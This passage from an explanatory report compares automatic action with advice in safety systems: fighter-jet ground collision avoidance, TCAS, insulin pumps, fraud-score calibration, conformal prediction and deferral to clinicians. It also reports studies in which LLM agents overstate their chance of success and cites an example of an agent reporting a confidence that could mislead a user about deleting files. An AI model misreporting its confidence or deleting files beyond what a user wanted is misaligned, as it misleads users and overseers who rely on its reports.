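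### Terrain warnings and Auto GCAS

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often because they are disoriented or can't see the terrain. Airliners have ground-proximity warnings that sound alarms such as "pull up". FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the guide to an open-source design project, credits such warnings with saving many lives. But the warnings don't help a pilot who is unconscious, or too disoriented or distracted to respond.

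A warning can also cause harm by prompting a dangerous reaction. Aerossurance's *HTAWS Technology* (2015) raises the question of whether an obstacle warning in poor weather prompted the pilot of a US air-ambulance helicopter to lose control in a fatal 2013 accident.

The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on F-16 fighters since late 2014. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with stored terrain heights. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

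Its designers ranked three rules, and a lower rule never outweighs a higher one. The first is "do no harm". For example, if the software can't verify which way up the aircraft is, it switches itself off, because a pull-up while inverted would send the aircraft into the ground. The second is "do not impede", which the FAA VAIL Project calls "Do Not Interfere". The software must not intervene unless a crash is imminent. The third is to avoid the ground.

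Preventing crashes ranks last among the automatic ground collision avoidance system's priorities because fighter pilots fly low and dive on purpose. The FAA VAIL Project points out that pilots will turn off a system that keeps interrupting them, which leaves them without its protection. Unwanted recoveries could also disorient pilots. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise argues that preventing nuisance warnings takes priority over recovering the aircraft.

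The late trigger makes this ranking workable. Unlike the cockpit alerts Colcombe studied, Auto GCAS doesn't have to leave a pilot time to react, so it can wait until an attentive pilot would almost certainly have pulled up. If the pilot hasn't done so by then, that is strong evidence that something is wrong. In the test programme that ended in 2010, the software made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command.

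Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives the same number of F-16s and adds three F-22s, although Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the F-22 uses a different system. Counting a save requires judging what the pilot would have done without the intervention. This is easy when the pilot was unconscious, as in two F-16 incidents over Nevada in 2020 described in Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*, but harder when the pilot was awake and might have recovered.

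Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. According to the FAA VAIL Project, no F-16 with Auto GCAS had crashed this way in more than eight years of use.

The US Navy's F/A-18 Super Hornets currently have a system that alerts the pilot and gives guidance on how to avoid the ground. The Navy is now moving to an upgrade that would fly the recovery automatically, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). AIAA's *Navy and Marines Corps Set to Install Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that the Navy and Marine Corps have admitted that automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal crashes.

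Airliners and light aircraft are harder to protect this way because they can't climb as steeply. The FAA VAIL Project's design for slower aircraft therefore chooses between a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. A longer manoeuvre has to start earlier, which brings back some of the uncertainty that the F-16 system avoids by waiting. Pilots also object to losing the final say, which the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR lists as an obstacle to using the technology on airliners.

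### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, helps prevent midair collisions. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will be at its closest. It first alerts the crew to the traffic. If the danger continues, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend or adjust the current climb or descent. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

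On most aircraft, TCAS is advisory by the default-outcome test, because nothing happens unless the pilot moves the controls. But the pilot has very little discretion. International rules require pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against an air traffic controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

The rules were less clear on 1 July 2002, when a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo Boeing approached each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A Swiss controller, working alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

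The controller's screen didn't show the TCAS instructions, and the Boeing's crew reported their descent too late for the controller to react. The German investigators named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the danger too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against their TCAS advisory. The investigators also blamed the rules on TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's crew had seconds to choose between the controller and TCAS, and when they followed the controller, the Boeing's correct response became dangerous.

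In January 2001, before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend and the other followed a TCAS instruction to do the same. About 100 people were injured. In 2003, the year after Überlingen, the UN's aviation agency stated explicitly that a resolution advisory overrides a controller's instructions.

The usual advantage of advice is that a person can reject it when they know better. That advantage is less clear here, because a pilot who knows better about their own aircraft may still not know what the other crew has been told to do. The coordination works only if both crews obey, which is a reason to limit each pilot's judgement even though neither system operates the controls.

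On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot flies the TCAS resolution advisory unless the pilot disconnects it, so the same instruction becomes an automatic action. The software still can't wait until the last instant, because an airliner needs many seconds to change height safely. Earlier information would help whether the pilot or the autopilot responds. Morast (2026), in *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, argues that pilots gain time when they combine TCAS with ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast.

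### Insulin

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much injected insulin can make them pass out within hours, while too little does damage over years and can cause a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood within a day. Many wear a sensor that estimates glucose every few minutes and sounds an alarm when it is low, often at 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L). At night, the wearer has to wake up and eat some sugar. In 2005, Buckingham and colleagues reported that children and teenagers woke to only 29 per cent of individual night-time alarms.

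One early automatic response to low glucose was to stop the insulin pump. In 2013, Bergenstal and colleagues published a three-month trial of 247 people who used pumps with glucose sensors and alarms. Half of them also had a feature that stopped insulin for up to two hours when glucose fell below a set level, unless the wearer intervened. That group's exposure to low glucose at night, measured by both depth and duration, was about 38 per cent lower than the other group's, and their average glucose control was no worse. Because both groups had alarms, the difference between them is an unusually clean estimate of what automatic action adds to a warning.

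Current systems adjust the dose all day. Control-IQ, which runs on Tandem pumps, forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead. In its ordinary mode, it reduces background insulin if the forecast is below 112.5 mg/dL, stops it below 70 and increases it above 160. If the forecast exceeds 180, it can also give a correction dose of 60 per cent of the calculated amount, at most once an hour and never more than 6 units. The wearer still enters meals and can turn the automation off.

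An insulin pump's software can stop insulin completely when it forecasts low blood sugar, but it adds insulin only in partial doses, because too little insulin is easier to correct than too much. If the pump wrongly withholds insulin for half an hour, it can supply more later. Insulin can't be removed from the body, so a person who receives too much needs sugar and may have to be monitored for hours.

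Auto GCAS can switch itself off if its sensors fail, but an insulin pump needs a different fallback because someone with type 1 diabetes would be in danger within hours if it stopped delivering insulin. If Control-IQ gets no glucose readings for 20 minutes, the pump returns to the background rate that the wearer has programmed, usually with a doctor's help.

That fallback doesn't catch readings that are wrong but plausible. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors could report falsely low glucose for long periods, and disclosed seven deaths possibly associated with the fault. Someone who believed such a reading might skip insulin or eat sugar they didn't need, and an automated pump might withhold insulin in response to it. A finger-prick test would reveal the error, but only if the wearer had a reason to do one.

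In trials, automated insulin delivery has improved glucose control without increasing low glucose. In a six-month trial published in 2019, Brown and colleagues randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to use either Control-IQ, an automated system, or a sensor with an ordinary pump. The Control-IQ group's time in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL rose from 61 to 71 per cent, while the other group's stayed at 59 per cent. One person using Control-IQ developed a dangerous build-up of acids after the pump's infusion set failed, which dosing software could not have corrected.

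In 2025, Kudva and colleagues reported similar benefits among 319 people with type 2 diabetes who used insulin. Over 13 weeks, time in range rose from 48 to 64 per cent with automated delivery, and from 51 to 52 per cent among people who kept their usual insulin method and wore a sensor.

### Acting later or earlier than the warning

In cars and fighter jets, the automatic response comes later than a warning would have to. Automated insulin delivery can act before the alarm. Control-IQ can cut insulin half an hour before glucose would reach the alarm level. An automatic system can wait only if its action works quickly, and insulin keeps working for hours, so a pump that waited for near-certainty would act too late. Acting early is safe only if each action is small or easy to correct, and a small cut in insulin does little harm if the forecast is wrong.

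Triggering late leaves the person little time to override a mistake. Emergency braking may be over in two seconds, before many drivers have understood what is happening. A conscious F-16 pilot can override Auto GCAS, but has to recognise within moments that the software is wrong. Designers of such systems therefore have to prevent most false activations beforehand, through testing and strict triggers. An insulin pump's wearer may have an hour to notice a bad adjustment, unless they are asleep.

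## What should a system's confidence mean, and who uses it?

An analyst and an automatic block use the same fraud score differently. The block only compares the score with its action threshold, so if the threshold is 0.80, payments that score 0.81 and 0.99 are both blocked. An analyst can combine the exact score with information the model wasn't given.

Suppose a payment in Portugal scores 0.30, and the analyst finds a note that the customer is travelling there. If such notes are ten times as common with good payments as with fraudulent ones, the odds of fraud fall from 3:7 to 3:70, which is a probability of about 0.04. With the costs used earlier, the bank should let the payment through. This calculation is correct only if about 30 per cent of payments that score 0.30 are fraudulent. If the true share is 60 per cent, the probability falls only to 0.13, and the analyst should phone the customer.

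*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and what happens. A calibrated score can still be useless. If 1 per cent of payments are fraudulent, a model that gives every payment a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate fraudulent payments from good ones. Researchers often measure this separation with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent payment scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

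### Calibration near the threshold

The most common measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To calculate it, a tester sorts the cases into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of cases that turned out as stated, and averages the gaps, giving bins with more cases more weight:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in the bin / all cases) × |average confidence − actual share|

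An average over all cases can hide how often a system is wrong in the cases where it acts. Suppose two banks each score 10,000 suspicious payments. Both block payments that score 0.95 and send the rest to analysts.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 payments that score 0.95 | 90% are fraudulent | 95% are fraudulent |
| 9,000 payments that score 0.30 | 30% are fraudulent | 20% are fraudulent |
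| ECE | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| Good payments blocked | 100 | 50 |

Bank A has a very low expected calibration error (ECE), but it blocks twice as many good payments as its scores imply. Bank B's ECE is 18 times as large, yet its automatic system blocks only as many good payments as its scores imply. The error affects Bank B's analysts, who start from a score of 0.30 when the true figure is 0.20.

Bank A may still be right to block. With the earlier costs and a perfect analyst, blocking is the cheapest choice when the probability of fraud is above 0.80, and the true probability here is 0.90. The bank does have more angry customers than it planned for. A calibration error leads to a wrong decision when the stated and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If payments that score 0.85 are fraudulent only 70 per cent of the time, blocking one costs 18 on average, while reviewing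 it would have cost 12.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, argue that calibration should be measured over ranges of scores, because most practical decisions depend on whether a probability passes a cutoff. They add that expected calibration error (ECE) is very hard to estimate when scores vary continuously. Their *cutoff calibration error* is calculated by taking the gap between the average score and the actual outcome rate in every range of scores, multiplying it by the share of cases in that range, and reporting the largest result. If this error is small, no adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order would improve the decisions much.

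Bank A scores only 0.005 even on this measure, because it blocks just a tenth of the payments. Dividing by that tenth recovers the five-point gap. The most useful figure for an acting system is therefore the error rate among the cases it acts on, and estimating that rate takes a fair number of cases. A model whose blocks are right 95 per cent of the time would make five or more mistakes in about one in ten samples of 50 blocks, so five mistakes in one sample wouldn't show that the true accuracy is 90 per cent.

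### Confidence in what?

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to clear out the old drafts of a report. The agent might be 98 per cent sure which files are old drafts, 99 per cent sure that the delete command will work, and only 60 per cent sure that the user wants the drafts permanently deleted rather than archived. If the agent reports 99 per cent, the number is correct, but the user may think it means the agent is 99 per cent sure that it has the right files or that the user wants them permanently deleted.

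Each doubt also needs a different remedy. An agent that is unsure which files are old can open them, and one that is unsure about a command can try it on a copy. Neither step helps if the request was unclear. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents rate at each step their confidence in the next action and how much the request left unspecified. If the second rating passed a set level, the agent asked the user.

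Matsnev tested this with five language models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked a necessary detail by design. The F1 score rewarded agents for asking when a detail was missing and penalised needless questions. On the household tasks, agents with two numbers scored 73 per cent higher on average than agents with a single confidence number, and 36 per cent higher than single-number agents that also kept a record of their earlier confidence.

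Even a good estimate of what the user would choose may not show that the user wants the software to make that choice. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation. Three AI advisors responded to each dilemma. The first recommended the option the person's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third argued from the person's values but recommended the opposite option.

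People chose to ask the third advisor 40 per cent of the time, the first 31 per cent and the second 29 per cent. An advisory system that only predicts and repeats the user's decision may be less welcome than one that offers a well-founded alternative. That preference weakened when people picked advisors for new tasks. They chose no advisor 12 per cent of the time when it would only be consulted, 27 per cent when it would draft a message and 38 per cent when it would act. Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so a difference in subject doesn't explain the rise from 12 to 38 per cent. However, the choices were hypothetical, and Park and colleagues inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire without asking people what they would do. Permission is a separate reason to ask, covered in a later section.

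### Many steps

An agent that is 98 per cent likely to get each step right may be unlikely to finish a long task correctly. If a task has 30 steps and the errors are independent, the chance of getting every step right is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55 per cent. To reach 95 per cent for the whole task, the agent would need a 99.8 per cent chance of getting each step right.

Small calibration errors grow in the same way. If the true figure per step is 97 per cent, the chance of completing the whole task correctly falls to 40 per cent. A one-point error that would hardly matter for a single recommendation becomes a 15-point error.

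Errors are often not independent. If the steps fail together, for example because the agent misread the request at the start, the chance of completing the whole task correctly could be as high as 98 per cent. If the failures never coincide, it could be as low as 40 per cent. An agent can also notice and repair its mistakes, and one that repaired half of them would finish correctly about 74 per cent of the time. Confidence per step is therefore not enough to work out an agent's reliability on a task. Under a rule that lets the agent continue whenever the next step is at least 95 per cent certain, it would go through all 30 steps even though its chance of completing the task correctly is close to even.

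### How well language models state their confidence

The alternative is to have the agent estimate its chance of completing the whole task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent wrote a solution, a second agent built on the same model reviewed the code and estimated the probability that it was correct.

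| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Seeing more of the work didn't clearly improve the models' estimates. Their estimates from before any code existed separated successes from failures slightly better than the reviews did, though the differences were small enough to be chance. During the work, confidence usually fell for two of the models, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Agreement between models didn't make their predictions reliable either. Before the work began, all three predicted the same outcome for 87 per cent of tasks, and only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct.

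Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, but a standard statistical correction of the original estimates cut it to 0.01. The correction brings the estimates closer to actual success rates, but it doesn't make them better at distinguishing correct code from incorrect code. The model's AUROC was only 0.58, so most of the corrected estimates would presumably be near 35 per cent, and hardly any would pass a threshold for accepting code without review.

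*Blind Spots* (2026) also found overconfidence in models that estimated their chance of completing command-line tasks after reading only the task descriptions. Their average estimates exceeded their actual success rates by 13 to 41 percentage points, with the largest gaps among small models. The models gave lower estimates on the harder of two sets of tasks, but their estimates fell by less than their success rates did.

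In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling. They dropped 13 that had already been solved or were badly stated. The model gave itself an average chance of 62 per cent on the other 87, but settled 9 of them (10 per cent).

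The probabilities still helped to rank the problems. The model settled three of the nine conjectures it gave 80 per cent or more, and two of the 42 it gave less than 60 per cent. A mathematician could use such numbers to choose where to start, but a system that acted on everything at 80 per cent or above would be wrong two times in three. How the model picked its problems may have made its overconfidence worse, because a list of problems that look easy will include many whose difficulty the model underestimated. An acting system selects its cases in a similar way, since it acts only on those with the highest confidence.

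Some models do much better on short questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which could be answered only by someone who had been at a particular place and time. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random and stating 25 per cent confidence gives 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the single human tester's 0.105, while five models scored worse than 0.1875. The Brier score also rewards right answers, so it doesn't measure calibration alone, but a reasonably accurate model that still scores worse than 0.1875 must be stating its confidence badly.

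Training can make an agent's confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small model when its stated confidence matched the eventual outcome of a task in a text-based simulation. Its confidence became a usable early warning of failure, and the model still completed as many tasks as before. However, it learned only which tasks it tended to fail and couldn't predict which attempts at the same task would fail. Its confidence can therefore help identify hard tasks to send to a person at the start, but it doesn't show whether to trust a particular result.

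### Showing confidence to people

A well-calibrated confidence score helps a person only if they have a better option when the score is low. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions, and after each one could keep their own answer or switch to a model's. Some also saw the model's confidence, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10". The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

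Participants who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when its confidence was above 80 per cent, as they should, but this did not make their final answers more accurate. The model was right 75 per cent of the time and the participants 65 per cent, and the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them. When low confidence led them to trust their own judgement, that judgement was usually no better than the model's.

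More recent experiments suggest that a person's own confidence is a poor guide to whether they should accept advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 49.8 per cent of answers right after seeing an AI's answer, although they knew the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. Adding an explanation made them more confident but not more accurate, at 48.8 per cent. When the AI's answer conflicted with theirs, each extra point of initial confidence was associated with 42 per cent lower odds of switching to it.

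The AI's certainty may have only a small effect on how sure people feel. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7, averaging about 5.9 when the AI was highly certain and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it wasn't. They were nearly as confident after wrong advice as after right advice.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people had observed in a system affected their acceptance of its advice more than its stated confidence did. It also cites evidence that hedged wording makes people accept less advice without making them more accurate. A vague "I may be wrong" lowers trust in right and wrong answers alike, so it does much less than a calibrated number to help people judge which answers are likely to be right.

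### Withholding advice

An advisory system can also withhold advice when its confidence is low. To do this, it compares its confidence with a threshold, as an acting system does, and the person never sees the number. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines how withholding some advice affects people's response to the advice they do get.

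The study's 455 participants made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. They chose first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. One group received advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

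| Participants | Switched after constant advice | Switched after selective advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as financially expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between experts and non-experts was statistically significant, but the fall among non-experts could be due to chance. "Experts" were the roughly 30 per cent of participants who rated their own financial skills highest. Participants' actual accuracy didn't predict how they responded to withheld advice.

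All the advice was sound, and the software withheld it at random, so better advice can't explain the result. Selective advice seems to have prevented a decline in self-rated experts' willingness to switch when their first answer was wrong. That willingness fell from 57 to 41 per cent over the experiment among those who received constant advice, but did not fall among those who received selective advice.

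Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, since people have to weigh every recommendation against their own view. The self-rated experts did report about 20 per cent less effort with selective advice, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 2.3 of the 15 percentage points, so most of the effect remains unexplained. The groups also differed in more than whether they received advice, because in the two cases where one group got none, the other got recommendations that could urge them to swap one good option for another. The researchers found no sign that this disagreement put the experts off.

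The result makes it harder for a designer to decide when the software should stay silent. A threshold that keeps confident users listening may make less confident users slightly less receptive, and it leaves them without help when the software is silent.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a probability. The method needs no assumptions about the model and few about the data, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a doctor who assesses photographs of skin conditions with a model's help.

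Suppose the doctor wants sets that contain the right diagnosis at least 90 per cent of the time. The developer takes 999 photographs that the model hasn't trained on and whose diagnoses are known. Each photograph gets a score, which is 1 minus the model's probability for the true diagnosis, so a high score means the model gave the true diagnosis a low probability. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 900th smallest as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.85, the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. For a new photograph with melanoma at 0.50, psoriasis at 0.30 and four other conditions at 0.05 each, the set would contain melanoma and psoriasis.

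The method works because a new photograph from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 scores. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of ranking 900th or lower, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model will produce large sets.

The guarantee holds on average over many cases. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 94 per cent of patients with common conditions and 54 per cent of those with rare ones, and a tenth of patients have rare conditions, the average is still 90 per cent. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers wrongly describe the guarantee as applying to each patient. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that a guarantee for each case is impossible in general.

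Software that acts whenever the set contains a single answer might be right less than 90 per cent of the time, because the 90 per cent applies to all sets together. A doctor who reads the set learns which diagnoses to check but not which is more likely, and so can't weigh a missed melanoma against an unnecessary appointment as directly as with a calibrated probability.

The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the ones used to set the cutoff. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks. Lee set the cutoffs with data from February to July 2020 and tested the sets on later data, as the COVID-19 pandemic continued. On every task, the sets were meant to contain the right answer 90 per cent of the time. The share that did fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard tests detected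 changes in the data on all eight tasks, so they couldn't show which sets had become useless. The worst failures were in models that relied heavily on a single input, although one such model still performed well.

The guarantee can fail even when the data stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small language models, changing only the numerical precision of their stored weights and their temperature, a setting that makes their probabilities more or less extreme. Operators often change such settings to save memory or speed up a service. On one test of difficult multiple-choice questions, the prediction sets contained the right answer 90.2 per cent of the time when the settings matched those used to find the cutoff. When the settings didn't match, the average was 63.9 per cent and the worst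 result was 50.8 per cent.

Doula and Mühlhäuser show that a developer can protect against this by finding a cutoff for every combination of settings and using the most cautious one, though this makes the lists longer. Lee likewise found that a method that keeps adjusting the cutoff restored the guarantee after the pandemic shift but made the lists much less informative. In the extreme case, a list of every possible diagnosis always contains the right one but gives the doctor no useful information.

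## Which cases should a system leave to a person?

In the payment example, the bank sent middling scores to an analyst because the likely cost of a mistake was higher than the cost of a review. Chow gave the general form of this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. Software with a *reject option* can decline to answer. Suppose a mistake costs 1 and declining costs d. If the software's best answer has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the software should decline when

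1 − p > d

If a review costs 12 per cent as much as a mistake, the software should answer only when it estimates at least an 88 per cent chance of being right.

Chow also showed that the error rate follows from the share of cases declined at each threshold. Suppose lowering the threshold from 0.91 to 0.90 lets the software answer 200 more cases. Each of those answers has a 90 to 91 per cent chance of being right, so the software will make about 19 more mistakes. This can be calculated without knowing the right answers, provided the probabilities are accurate. If they aren't, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer. Software that is overconfident only when it answers "healthy" might need a threshold of 0.97 for that answer and 0.88 for "ill".

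### Comparing the machine with the person

Chow's rule takes no account of who gets the declined case. A doubtful X-ray may be just as doubtful to the radiologist, in which case the hospital pays for a review and gains nothing. *Learning to defer*, which Madras and colleagues introduced in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), also estimates how well the available person would do. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when all mistakes are equally bad. The software should defer when

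max over y of P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x)

Here x is what the software knows about the case, Y is the correct answer and M is the person's answer. The left side is the chance that the software's best answer is correct, and the right side is the chance that the person is correct on a case like this one. If a review carries a penalty d, the right side becomes P(M = Y | x) − d. Chow's rule is the special case in which the person is always correct.

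Suppose a clinic has 1,000 scans to classify, of which 600 are easy, 300 are medium and 100 are hard.

| Scans | Machine gets right | Person gets right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 easy | 594 (99%) | 570 (95%) | Machine |
| 300 medium | 255 (85%) | 270 (90%) | Person |
| 100 hard | 60 (60%) | 80 (80%) | Person |
| All 1,000 | 909 | 920 | |

If the machine handles the easy scans and the person takes the rest, they get 594 + 270 + 80 = 944 right. This is more than either gets alone, and the person reads only 400 scans.

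The person's time is better spent on the hard scans than on the medium ones. Reading the 100 hard scans prevents 20 mistakes, while reading the 300 medium ones prevents only 15. If a mistake costs 100 and a review costs 12, the clinic should defer only the hard scans, and it will get 929 scans right. Chow's rule would defer the medium scans too, because the machine is less than 88 per cent sure of them. The clinic would then spend an extra 3,600 on reviews to prevent mistakes that would cost 1,500.

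Cases aren't labelled easy or hard in advance, so a developer has to estimate how likely the classifier and the person each are to be right. The estimate for the person comes from past cases with a record of both the person's answer and the right one. A developer could train the classifier first, then train a second model to predict when the person will be right, and compare the two estimates. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the classifier is too simple to learn everything. In their example, the classifier can only separate answers with a straight line, which doesn't work for the larger of two groups, though the person judges that group perfectly. A classifier trained on all the cases tries to fit both groups and does badly on both. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the person. Their method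 adds "defer" to the classifier's possible answers and gives less weight in training to cases that the person already gets right.

The same comparison works with several people. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes methods that assign each expert a cost for each case, so that a difficult scan can go to a specialist and a routine one to someone cheaper.

### When the system only advises

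In an advisory version of the clinic, the person reads all 1,000 scans, and the software defers by giving no advice. If it advises on the easy scans and the person always follows the advice, the total correct is again 944, but the person has read 600 more scans. If the person ignores the advice, the total is 920. The total can exceed 944 only if the person follows most of the advice and also catches some of the software's six mistakes.

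If a system that acts leaves a case to a person unnecessarily, someone has to review a case the software could have handled. An advisory system that does the same withholds advice that might have helped. A confident mistake takes effect when the system acts on its own, but a person may still catch it when the system only advises. Whether a system should offer advice depends on how well people combine it with what they know.

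Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy by agreement with five experienced specialists, since most chest conditions have no definitive test. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the predictions were confident and fell when they were uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

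The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as evidence independent of their own readings, although both were based on the same X-ray. Even where the predictions helped, the AI alone usually did better than a radiologist who had seen them. The radiologists also worked no faster with the predictions.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to divide the cases, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10 per patient. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed case costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51 per cent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be best for them to read many more cases with the AI's help. The researchers calculated this policy from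 the experiment's data, one condition at a time, and did not try it in a hospital.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a similar result from a separate experiment on online fact-checking. The best policy automated the cases on which the AI was confident and gave people the rest. Showing people the AI's prediction was better than withholding it, but the benefit was negligible.

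### CoDoC

Hospitals often can't retrain a diagnostic AI, because regulators approved it in a fixed form or its maker keeps the code private. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), most of them at Google, designed a deferral system called CoDoC for this situation in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. CoDoC needs only a confidence score from the AI. It uses past cases to estimate how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, and it defers to the clinicians at scores where they do better. A setting determines how heavily missed disease counts relative to false alarms.

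Several ranges of scores may look equally good when a hospital has few past cases with cancer. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing made little difference with large sets of past cases, but it worked better than searching directly for thresholds on a small American set.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle a disagreement. When CoDoC chose which mammograms to leave to this whole process, the combined system produced 25 per cent fewer false positives than the process alone and missed no more cancers. The average number of human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman.

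In detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5 to 15 per cent for three commercial AI products but did not improve the two most accurate ones. To find out whether a better rule could improve them, the researchers let CoDoC choose up to ten ranges of scores and train on the test cases. Even with this unfair advantage, it hardly beat the AI alone. Those two products were so much better than the radiologists that their scores revealed almost no cases worth deferring. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

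All of these tests were simulations on old records. The clinicians had read every case in the ordinary way, so the results can't show how they would behave if CoDoC chose their cases.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a more cautious division of work. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI.

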